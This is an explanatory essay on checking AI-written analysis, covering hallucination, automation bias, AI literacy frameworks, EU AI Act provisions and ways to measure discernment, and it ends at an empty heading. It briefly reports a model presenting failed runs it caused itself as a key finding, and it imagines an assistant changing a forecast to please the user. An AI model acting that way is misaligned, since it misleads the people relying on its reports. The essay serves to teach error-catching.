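# Discernment and Diligence as Safeguards in AI-Assisted Analysis

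## Analytical work done with AI and how it goes wrong

Analytical work draws conclusions from evidence, as in a market report, legal memo, diagnosis or policy briefing. People now give much of this work to language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write answers, reports and code on request. Assistants are products built on these models, and the best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

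AI assistants make mistakes, and users are usually left to catch them. Frameworks for working well with AI describe two skills this requires, discernment (judging what the AI has produced) and diligence (checking the work and taking responsibility for it). Whether these skills can protect users depends a good deal on what the mistakes look like and why people let them pass.

### How a language model produces an answer

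A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. From the user's request, any attached documents and the text it has already written, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training sets these probabilities. The developer first adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of writing, then trains it further on tasks where people or automatic tests score its answers. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before a final answer, and most assistants can search the web or run code.

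A language model writes by producing likely continuations of a text, and nothing in this procedure requires a sentence to be true. A model trained on millions of citations can reproduce their form almost perfectly, with an organization, a year, a title and a percentage, but its training data may have contained very little about whether a particular survey exists. The likeliest continuation is still a well-formed citation, so the model produces one. The result is a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or has no source. Web search reduces the problem because it can put the real document into the text the model works from, but the model can still pick the wrong passage or misreport the right one.

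The way developers and testers score models adds to this. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that independently tests AI models, pointed out that rewarding right answers without penalizing wrong ones gives models, and the companies training them, an incentive to attempt every question. Students do the same on exams without negative marking.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models express fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. The wording therefore gives little warning that an answer is false, and readers, including professionals, may mistake polish for reliability. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up.

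### A market report with four errors

To distinguish the kinds of error, suppose a company that makes electric cargo bikes wants to know whether to start selling in a neighboring country. A manager asks an AI assistant, which writes a 12-page market report recommending that the company go ahead. The report makes 40 checkable claims, and four of them are wrong.

| Error | The claim in the report | What is wrong | Where the fault shows |
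|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A 2025 survey by the national retailers' association found that 62% of small shops plan to buy a cargo bike. | The association exists. It never ran such a survey. | Outside the report |
| Wrong calculation | Sales rose from 40,000 to 46,000 bikes in a year, which is growth of 25%. | Growth was 15%. | On the page |
| Missing fact | A state subsidy of €1,000 per bike will support demand for the next five years. | The subsidy is real, but it ends next March. Without it the company would lose money. | Outside the report |
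| Unsupported inference | Towns with more cycle lanes buy more cargo bikes, so the lanes now planned will raise sales. | A table in the report shows that those towns are also larger and richer, which could explain the sales. | On the page |

A careful reader can find the mistake in the growth rate because both sales figures appear beside it, and an increase of 6,000 on 40,000 is 15%, not 25%. If the assistant had given only the 25%, the reader would have needed the sales data to find the mistake. A reader can also spot the faulty inference about cycle lanes from the text alone, but only by asking how else the towns differ.

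The missing link may make a reader suspicious of the survey, but a citation's appearance doesn't show whether it is real. Verification in the strict sense means comparing a claim with something independent of the AI's answer, so someone has to look for the survey or ask the association.

The missing fact is probably the hardest of the four to catch. A reader who looks up the subsidy will find that it exists and is worth €1,000, and may well mark the claim correct. The reader has to ask when the subsidy ends to discover the problem, and nothing in the report prompts that question. Real models also omit facts. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software code, because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers.

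The four errors also differ in how much they matter. Correcting the growth rate would trim the sales forecast, while learning about the end of the subsidy would reverse the recommendation. The fact that 90% of the report's claims are correct is therefore a poor guide to whether the manager can act on it.

### How good AI analysis is now

Current models are good at some kinds of analytical work and poor at others. Bengio and colleagues call their abilities "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but, as of February 2026, still had trouble with some simpler tasks, such as recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, don't show this unevenness because they favor tasks that are easy to grade.

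In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tried a more demanding test by giving six models its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the 11 tasks covered five areas, including short research reports, research design and graphics. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. The graders then applied the standards Epoch sets for its staff.

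*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the items on the graders' list. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back all of this work if a human employee had submitted it. The 65% score doesn't mean that the models were two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because they may have met mostly the easier items. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. One basic charting task had been dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

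One of the failures is a real case similar to the cycle-lane inference. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone reading only the finding would have had no reason to doubt it, because the evidence against it was in the experiment's settings.

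The models tested in October were weak at open-ended work. According to Mantell and Stewart, they fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results, which is a serious weakness in an analyst. Newer models were available by November, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's combined index of benchmark results. These results come from a handful of tasks at one organization with high standards, and a person who works alongside the model and corrects it may get more out of it. Still, the results suggest that someone needs to review an unaided first draft, even from the best available model.

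A narrower question, and one that has been measured better, is how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know the correct one. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 unpublished factual questions, which models can answer in their own words, without tools such as web search, or decline to answer. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is really a guessing rate. It is the share of questions on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly.

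In autumn 2026 this rate varied widely between models. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Artificial Analysis put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later Artificial Analysis measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

It is easy to misread a figure like 59% as the share of all answers that are false. To get the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, one multiplies the guessing rate by the share it failed to answer correctly:

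wrong answers as a share of all questions = guessing rate × (1 − share answered correctly)

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 can be estimated from its overall score of 48 on the test, which Artificial Analysis scores from −100 to 100, with zero meaning as many wrong answers as right ones. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the Gemini figures, then Opus 5.5, with its guessing rate of 50%, answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. It got more questions right than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

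Even the corrected figures don't estimate how many errors a market report will contain, because the test questions are hard and an assistant writing a report can usually search the web. Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed questions that had become too easy when it revised the test in October. The rate is still relevant to the retailers' survey because it shows how readily a model produces an answer where it should leave a blank. Newer models are not reliably better in this respect. On the earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but on the revised version it is higher for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, and higher for Carbon than for Argon.

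### Automation bias

Errors do harm when people accept them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it, is older than language models. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in research on the computerized aids that were taking over much of the monitoring in aircraft cockpits. In an experiment they published with Mark Burdick in 1999, volunteers monitored a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. The volunteers without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that the aid failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed its advice when properly working instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

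Both errors can occur with the market report. A manager makes an error of commission by repeating the 62% figure to the board, and an error of omission by never asking when the subsidy ends, because the assistant did not mention it.

Trusting a machine too little is also a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the modern version of this idea to Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who in 1997 described the misuse of automation (relying on it too much) and its disuse (relying on it too little) as opposite failures. Over-reliance is the act of accepting AI output that is wrong. Its causes include automation bias, which is a tendency in people's judgment, as well as lack of time and an organization that treats the system as an authority.

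The bias is probably at least as strong with language models. The volunteers in the flight simulator had the contrary evidence in front of them on other instruments, while the manager with the market report has to look for it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that when a task demands more attention than people can spare, they may fall back on the model's output without verifying it, and verifying 40 claims takes a lot of attention. The jaggedness of the models makes this worse, because a reader who has found the difficult parts of a report to be correct will expect the easy parts to be correct too.

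Incident records support this, though they are rough evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models sort 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and counted a case as over-reliance only where all three agreed. The number of such cases rose between 2015 and 2025, but AI use rose too, and people report only some of what goes wrong, so the increase alone means little. The share of cases is more informative. Over-reliance remained a sustained share of all reported incidents throughout the decade, even as AI systems became far more capable.

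## How frameworks and laws define the skills

A competency framework lists the skills people need for an activity. To be useful, it must be specific enough for teachers to teach each skill and for examiners to recognize it. Schools use frameworks to plan courses, employers to write job profiles, and governments to compare populations.

*DigComp 3.0* (Cosgrove and Cachia, 2025), the European Commission's framework for digital skills in general, divides digital competence into 21 competences in five areas and describes four levels of proficiency. It also lists more than 500 learning outcomes, which are statements of what a person should know, understand or be able to do after a course. These serve as indicators because an examiner can turn each one into a question or a task.

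The terms "discernment" and "diligence" come from a much shorter document, which two professors wrote mainly for universities.

### The AI Fluency Framework

Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed the AI Fluency Framework from their joint research and the courses they had taught since the 2023–24 academic year. Dakan is a game designer who teaches creative technologies at Ringling College of Art and Design in Florida, and Feller is a professor of information systems at University College Cork in Ireland. They released a first version in January 2025, and Ireland's Higher Education Authority published the current version, 1.1, in December 2025.

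*The AI Fluency Framework* (Dakan and Feller, 2025) defines AI fluency as the ability to work with AI effectively, efficiently, ethically and safely. It divides this ability into four competencies, called the 4 Ds. All four come up in the case of the manager who asks an assistant for a market report on cargo bikes.

| Competency | What it covers | In the cargo-bike case |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Deciding whether, when and how to use AI, and which parts of the work to keep | The manager hands over the market research but keeps the decision to expand. |
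| Description | Telling the AI what to produce, how to go about it and how to behave | The manager asks for 12 pages with a source for every figure. |
| Discernment | Judging what the AI produced, how the work with it is going and how it behaves | The manager notices that the growth rate doesn't match the sales figures. |
| Diligence | Using AI responsibly, disclosing its role, and verifying and vouching for the result | The manager looks for the retailers' survey before the report goes to the board. |

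Each competency has three parts, making 12 in all. Dakan and Feller give no proficiency levels or learning outcomes like those in DigComp, so anyone grading a student's discernment has to work out what good and poor discernment look like.

The framework's roots in creative work affect where it puts fact-checking. Dakan and Feller judge an AI's product by its quality, relevance and effectiveness, as an editor or art director would. They put fact-checking, testing for accuracy and validating claims under diligence. The glossary for Anthropic's *AI Fluency* course also lists accuracy under discernment. In analytical work it helps to separate judging quality from checking facts, because a manager can correctly judge a report to be relevant, well organized and persuasive even though it cites a survey that doesn't exist.

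Dakan and Feller also distinguish three modes of working with AI. In automation, the AI carries out a task that a person defines. In augmentation, the person and the AI work on the task together. In agency, the person sets up the AI to do future tasks independently, sometimes for other people. The manager who asks for a finished market report is automating. Working through the market with the assistant one question at a time would be augmentation, and setting up an agent to send the board a new report every month would be agency. Agency leaves fewer opportunities for checking than augmentation, because the person who set up the monthly report may never read the one that contains a mistake, while someone who helped build an argument has seen its parts.

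Description and discernment work as a loop. The user asks for something, judges the answer, revises the request and judges the new answer. Anthropic's *The 4D Framework*, a lesson in one of the courses that teach the framework, places this loop inside a larger one, in which the user decides what role AI should have in the work. The inner loop is a sensible way to improve a draft, but its value for safety is limited because it stops when the user judges the draft good enough. If the manager spots the wrong growth rate, the next draft will have the right one. But no draft will mention the end of the subsidy unless something prompts the manager to ask about it, and by the fifth draft the report will look better and the manager will probably trust it more.

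On the AI Fluency Framework website, Dakan and Feller describe their work as "a descriptive and normative model of Human-AI interaction", meaning that it covers both what people do and what they ought to do. The claim that people who learn the 4 Ds make fewer mistakes is causal and needs separate evidence, but it is easy to read into the framework, partly because of how the skills are defined. Dakan and Feller define discernment as "accurately assessing the usefulness of AI outputs", so a person who assesses them inaccurately doesn't have discernment. If accuracy is part of the meaning, discerning users catch errors by definition, and it remains an open question whether a given person has become discerning after a given course.

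Dakan and Feller wrote the framework, but they worked with Anthropic, which sells the assistant Claude, to produce the four free online courses that teach it. Ireland's Higher Education Authority paid part of the cost. According to Anthropic's *AI Diligence Statement*, two of the company's employees supplied technical and practical content for the main course, and Claude helped with its structure, exercises and drafting.

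Anthropic has a commercial interest in this material because it sells an AI assistant and gains when people feel able to use one. A framework that asks users to verify and vouch for the output also places much of the responsibility for errors on the customer. Dakan and Feller write that responsible use of AI is as important as responsible design, a position a vendor can easily accept. This interest doesn't make the advice bad. The framework isn't tied to any product, the course materials are free for others to adapt, and telling people to check facts does little to promote the seller. The sponsorship is a stronger reason to be cautious about claims that the courses work than to doubt the advice, especially when the numbers come from Anthropic's own teaching platform.

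### What other frameworks say about checking

Governments and international bodies have also written frameworks, usually under the broader name of AI literacy. These cover much more than checking AI output, including ethics, privacy, how AI systems work and how to build them. They differ on what a person should do with an AI's answer more than their similar vocabulary suggests.

The most concrete advice comes from the U.S. Department of Labor (2026), which issued its AI Literacy Framework on February 13 as voluntary guidance for job centers, colleges and other organizations that train workers. According to THE Journal's *Department of Labor Report Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026), the department defines AI literacy as a basic set of competencies that let people "use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly", with a focus on generative AI. One of the framework's five areas is evaluating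 AI outputs. *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips, summarizes this area as assessing whether an output is accurate, complete and appropriate. This includes verifying facts, spotting logical errors and using human judgment instead of treating the AI as the final authority. A separate area, on responsible use, covers accountability for the finished work.

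That short list covers all four errors in the cargo-bike report. Verifying facts would expose the invented survey, and checking for logical errors could reveal both the wrong growth rate and the faulty inference about cycle lanes. "Complete" is the most useful word on the list, because only a search for gaps would reveal the end of the subsidy. Telling workers to look for gaps does not teach them how to find them, which takes knowledge of the subject.

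The OECD and the European Commission wrote their framework for primary and secondary schools and launched the final version on June 18, 2026. According to the abstract of the OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, AI literacy should help pupils judge what an AI produces, as well as teach them how the technology works and how to use it in creative and ethical ways. Rowe (2026), in an announcement with the same title, lists four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The framework sets expectations for each competence at basic, intermediate and advanced levels, which gives teachers the indicators that Dakan and Feller leave out.

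Rowe also points out that pupils learn to decide when not to use AI, and that the final version gives more weight than the draft to metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Both features bear on over-reliance. Deciding not to use AI is a form of what Dakan and Feller call delegation, and it may be the best protection for someone who couldn't check the answer. For example, a pupil who knows too little history to notice a false date is safer with the textbook.

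DigComp 3.0, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) released on November 27, 2025, spreads AI across the whole framework instead of giving it an area of its own. Evaluation belongs to the area on searching for information, where people should judge how relevant a source is and "critically evaluate digital sources, content, and processes used to generate them" (reproduced in Ikanos' *European Digital Competence Framework DigComp 3.0*). This treats an AI's answer as one more thing found online. The advantage is that people already have habits for judging websites and news stories, such as asking who wrote something and when. Those habits work less well on an assistant's answer, which has no author with a reputation to lose and may cite sources that don't exist.

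UNESCO published two frameworks in 2024, one for students and one for teachers. The student version has 12 competencies, grouped under a human-centered mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. Two of them, "human accountability" and "safe and responsible use", are close to diligence. None of the 12 is named for evaluating an AI's answers. UNESCO says more about what AI should be for and how to build it than about how a reader should assess a particular paragraph.

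The frameworks mostly agree that people should evaluate AI output and remain responsible for how they use it, but they offer much less guidance on how much checking is enough. The manager has 40 claims to check and perhaps one afternoon to do it. She or he needs to know which five or six could change the decision, and an instruction to evaluate critically doesn't identify them.

### AI literacy in EU law

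AI literacy is also covered by law in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, and on deployers, who use them for any purpose except personal, non-professional ones. If the cargo-bike company is in the EU, it is a deployer.

Article 3(56) of the EU AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and the people whom AI affects "to make an informed deployment of AI systems", and to become aware of the opportunities, the risks and the harm AI can cause. This definition covers deciding to use AI and knowing in general what might go wrong, so it is considerably wider than discernment and diligence. It is weaker in one respect, because it doesn't mention judging a particular output or verifying a claim.

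Article 4 bases a duty on this definition, and the wording of that duty changed in 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new texts. Under the original wording, which had applied since February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. Under the new wording, they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, but need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. Under both versions, companies must take account of people's knowledge and experience and the setting in which they use the AI, so a law firm has more reason to teach its staff to check citations than a company that uses AI to plan delivery routes.

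The change came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to make the Act simpler to apply. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 went further and would have replaced the duty on companies with measures to encourage them, as Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* explains. The Parliament and the Council kept a duty but softened it, and the new law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Descriptions of Article 4 from before that date, including many guides for employers, are therefore out of date, as are reports that the duty was about to disappear.

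The legislators gave their reasons for the change in recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Companies and other stakeholders had told them that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy didn't suit every kind of provider and deployer, and data showed that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The recital contains no finding on whether staff at companies that had followed the old rule made more or fewer mistakes with AI.

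The European Commission told companies in its published answers that even the earlier, stricter wording of Article 4 of the EU AI Act did not oblige them to measure what their employees knew about AI. A company could aim for a "sufficient" level of AI literacy without testing whether anyone had reached it. The new text makes this clearer because it requires an effort and states that no particular result is required.

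The Commission now has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, has to adopt recommendations that take account of European competence frameworks. Recital 8 names DigComp and the school framework as examples. Documents that began as aids for teachers may therefore influence what regulators regard as good practice for employers.

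### Automation bias in Article 14

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems are stricter and come closer to discernment. High-risk systems include certain products with safety functions and systems for sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice. The Commission once estimated that they make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

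Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider has to supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it "are enabled", as appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on its output, interpret that output correctly, and disregard or override it. People often summarize this as a requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias, but an overseer who forgets about it has not broken Article 14, and neither has the provider if it did what was needed to make awareness possible.

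Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the Act's provision on automation bias the first rule of EU law, to their knowledge, that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. It is also the only psychological bias the Act names, and they found no explanation for the choice in the law's history. Their main criticism is that the duty to enable awareness of the bias falls on the provider, while the bias occurs in the deployer's organization, when someone the provider may never meet accepts a wrong recommendation. Article 26(2) separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, but it does not require them to address the bias itself.

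Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could enforce the rule. Proving that an overseer over-relied on a system requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and in many cases nobody knows that. They suggest that the technical standards now in preparation should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be responsible for the result.

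One provision goes beyond awareness and requires verification. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely by their face or another biometric feature, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum work. Unlike the literacy provisions, the rule makes clear who must check a result, and how many people must do so, before the deployer acts on it.

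The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 alone but postponed its application. The high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, for systems in the listed sensitive areas, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, the soft duty in Article 4 is in force but the firmer one in Article 14 is not. Writing a market report is not a high-risk use, and neither is most of the analytical work people do with general assistants, so the cargo-bike company's assistant would probably never fall under Article 14.

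### How to measure competence

A framework that lists a skill invites the question of who has it. Researchers and employers use three main methods to find out.

| Method | What the person does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating scale | Rates their own ability | "I can tell when an AI's answer is wrong", from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) | People may misjudge their own ability. |
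| Knowledge test | Answers questions that have a right answer | A multiple-choice question on why language models invent citations | People who know the answer may still not check citations at work. |
| Performance test | Does the task itself | Finding the errors that an examiner has planted in a market report | It takes long to build and mark, and people may check more carefully because they know it is a test. |

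Self-rating is the cheapest of these and very common. Most of the 16 AI literacy scales that the psychologist Tomáš Lintner reviewed in 2024 relied on it. Official statistics use a similar method. Cosgrove and Cachia's figure that 56% of adults in the EU had at least basic digital skills in 2023 comes from a survey that asks people what they have done online in the past three months and counts each activity as a sign of the matching skill. One of those activities is checking whether information found online is true, and a person who checked and reached the wrong conclusion counts the same as one who reached the right one.

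A high self-rating is weak evidence of skill in most fields. In 2014, the psychologists Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with their measured performance. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Self-ratings therefore account for about 8% of the differences in performance (0.29 squared). The meta-analyses did not cover the use of language models, so the correlation for AI skills could be higher or lower.

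It may be lower for catching errors, because people learn how good they are at something from feedback, and an error that a reader misses in an AI's report usually leaves no trace until much later, if ever. The manager who found the wrong growth rate will remember finding it but won't count the three mistakes that got through. A reader who catches one error in four can therefore come away with much the same impression as one who catches them all, since both looked for mistakes and found some.

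Changes in self-ratings after a course are also hard to interpret. A course can raise people's confidence faster than their skill. Students can also discover how much there is to know and rate themselves lower even though they have improved.

A performance test avoids this if the examiner counts both the errors a reader catches and the correct claims the reader rejects. Suppose a reader marks ten of the cargo-bike report's 40 claims as wrong, including three of its four errors. The reader has caught 75% of the errors and rejected seven of the 36 correct claims, or 19%. The 25% of errors missed measures over-reliance, and the 19% of correct claims rejected measures under-reliance. Counting only the errors caught would give full marks to someone who rejected all 40 claims, including the 36 correct ones.

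Another option is to observe people at work. Anthropic has tried a version of this with its AI Fluency Index, which records how often Claude users show behaviors drawn from the 4 Ds. These counts show whether people appear to be checking, but not whether the checking succeeds.

### Adoption and testing

To test whether a framework protects against error, a researcher would teach it to a randomly chosen group, then give that group and an untaught group the same AI-written reports containing known mistakes. The framework would pass if the taught group accepted fewer of the mistakes without rejecting more correct statements.

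Dakan and Feller's evidence for their own framework concerns adoption and completion. They report more than 90,000 enrollments in the courses on Anthropic's platform, including some from over 750 higher education institutions, and completion rates about twice as high as is typical for online courses. The London School of Economics has adopted the main course, and UT Austin's *The AI Fluency Framework* presents the 4 Ds as the university's own approach. This is a good record for a teaching aid less than two years old, and it shows that people want the material and many finish it. Dakan and Feller don't report whether those who finished accept fewer wrong answers than they did before, or than people who never enrolled.

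The public bodies relied mainly on consultation. DigComp 3.0 drew on a review of research and contributions from around 300 experts and stakeholders, and more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft of the school framework. The US Labor Department offers its framework as a resource for designing programs and asks users for feedback. Consultation on this scale is a reasonable way to check that a list of skills has no obvious gaps and that teachers can use it. It can't show that teaching the skills reduces errors, because it collects opinions about the list without observing learners.

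The first large measurement will probably come from schools. The OECD's PISA study, which compares 15-year-olds across countries, will assess media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029. KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026) notes that the school framework contributes to this assessment. The OECD plans to have pupils work with simulated online tools, which would make it a performance test. The results should show how well teenagers in different countries judge AI output, but they can show whether the framework made the difference only if some schools have taught it and comparable ones have not.

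## Discernment: judging what the AI has produced

The AI Fluency Framework divides discernment into three kinds according to what the user examines. *The 4Ds* (Dakan and Feller, 2025), a one-page summary, defines product discernment as evaluating the accuracy, appropriateness, coherence and relevance of what the AI produces. Process discernment is evaluating how the AI arrived at that output, including any logical errors, lapses in attention or unsuitable steps in its reasoning. Performance discernment is evaluating how the AI behaves during the interaction, including whether its communication style works for the user.

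In product discernment, the manager starts by asking whether the 12 pages of the cargo-bike report answer the board's question, whether the figures agree with one another, and whether the detail suits people who have to decide about money. These checks are enough to find the wrong growth rate. They may also make the manager suspicious of the retailers' survey, since 62% is a surprisingly large share of small shops, but only verification, which is part of diligence, can settle whether the survey exists.

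Process discernment applies to the inference from cycle lanes to sales, which is a logical error. It may also apply to the subsidy. If the assistant opened a ministry page that gave the end date but left the date out of the report, that was a lapse in attention. The manager could discover it by checking which pages the assistant used and what it took from each.

Performance discernment means judging how the assistant behaved while producing the report, which the report itself doesn't show. Suppose the manager remarks that the sales forecast looks low, and the assistant raises it without any new data. The new forecast may be correct, but the manager now has a reason to trust the assistant's other figures less. The definition's emphasis on communication style can hide this problem. For example, Anthropic's lesson on discernment has learners ask whether Claude was "responsive to feedback and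 direction", and an assistant that changed a forecast just because the manager questioned it would meet that criterion.

### Skepticism, expertise and calibration

A user who distrusts everything an AI writes will accept few errors, but will also throw away good work. Discernment means telling the two apart. Psychologists have a standard way to separate this ability from a general habit of doubt, called signal detection theory, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. It starts from two rates, the share of errors that a person corrects (the hit rate) and the share of true statements that the person wrongly changes (the false-alarm rate). The measure of sensitivity, d′, is the distance between them:

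d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes about 0.67. The reader in the earlier example, who catches three of the report's four errors (75%) and rejects 19% of its correct claims, has a d′ of about 1.5. A more suspicious reader also catches three errors but rejects 27 of the 36 correct claims. Both rates are 75%, so d′ is zero, the same as for someone who rejects three claims in four at random. Four errors are too few for a stable score. If the first reader had caught two errors instead of three, d′ would have dropped to about 0.9, so an examiner needs several reports to measure one person.

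How suspicious a reader should be is a separate matter, and it depends on the situation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, which in words is:

threshold = (share of true claims ÷ share of false claims) × (stakes on a true claim ÷ stakes on a false claim)

The stakes on a false claim are the gain from catching it plus the loss from missing it, and the stakes on a true claim are the gain from leaving it alone plus the loss from wrongly changing it. In the cargo-bike report 90% of the claims are true, so with equal stakes the threshold is 9, which means the manager should reject a claim only if the signs of trouble are at least nine times as likely to appear in a false claim as in a true one. But the decision depends on the subsidy. If the stakes are nine times as high when the subsidy claim is false as when it is true, the threshold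 falls to 1, and much weaker signs justify rejecting the claim or looking into it.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same theory to model how people take advice from AI. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, the person does best by leaning toward neither accepting nor rejecting advice. When the AI is more accurate, leaning toward acceptance improves the results. A fixed habit of doubt therefore worsens results more as models improve, while the ability to tell good advice from bad remains useful.

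Discernment draws on subject expertise, but experts can still fail to use what they know. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) examined whether an AI tool's design changes how much evidence people require before they decide, and found that subject expertise did not protect them from this effect. An economist who knows that richer towns buy more of most things may still fail to question the cycle-lane argument when the report presents it as a finding.

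Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, is easily confused with discernment. A reader who is 90% confident in each of 40 claims, 36 of which are correct, is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which four are wrong. Another reader might rank the four errors as the least likely claims to be true, yet still be 95% sure of each. That reader is discerning but badly calibrated, and will probably let the errors through. Catching errors takes some of both skills, because a reader has to rank the claims correctly and doubt the lowest ones enough to act.

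### Right answers, bad arguments and mistaken experts

A right conclusion can rest on bad reasoning. Suppose the neighboring country turns out to be an excellent market, but only because its postal service is about to replace its vans with cargo bikes, which the report never mentions. The recommendation to expand was right, even though the cycle-lane argument for it was wrong. The bad argument does no harm if the company makes this decision only once, but it does if the company uses the same argument to choose where to open its shops. The manager also can't know in advance that the conclusion is right, and has to judge it by the reasons given. Scientists face the same problem with calculations. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of 106 problems for testing AI in theoretical physics, is based on the principle that numerical agreement alone doesn't establish that an analytical argument is valid.

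The opposite case, a wrong conclusion that reads well, exposes a weakness in the definition of product discernment. Accuracy, appropriateness, coherence and relevance usually go together in a competent human analyst's work, so readers learn to infer one from the others. That inference is unreliable for AI output. The cargo-bike report is coherent, relevant and well suited to its audience, but its recommendation would lose the company money. Consultants working with AI have also produced well-written memos with wrong conclusions. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent answers reduce the signals of difficulty that normally prompt people, especially novices, to monitor their own thinking. Someone writing a market report by hand will get stuck on the subsidy because the forecast needs a figure for each year, but someone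 reading a finished report won't run into that difficulty.

Experts can also be wrong where the AI is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The specialists also supplied solutions, and graders compared the AI agents' numerical answers with them. At first GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, appeared to have failed several problems. The graders looked more closely and consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. In each case the corrected solution matched Astra's answer, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

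Even with a specialist's written solution to work from, a grader who had stopped at the first comparison would have rejected correct answers, which is under-reliance. Examining both answers when they disagreed prevented this error. But if the specialist and the model had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check them.

The models' errors in this test suggest that discernment gets harder as models improve. Chandra and colleagues write that some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert. On a four-dimensional problem, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from a published paper that hold only in five dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5 failed only four problems, and its errors were subtle. In one, it took its starting data from a relevant paper instead of using the data given in the question. The method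 was sound and the source was real, so a reader could catch the error only by going back to the question.

### Displayed reasoning

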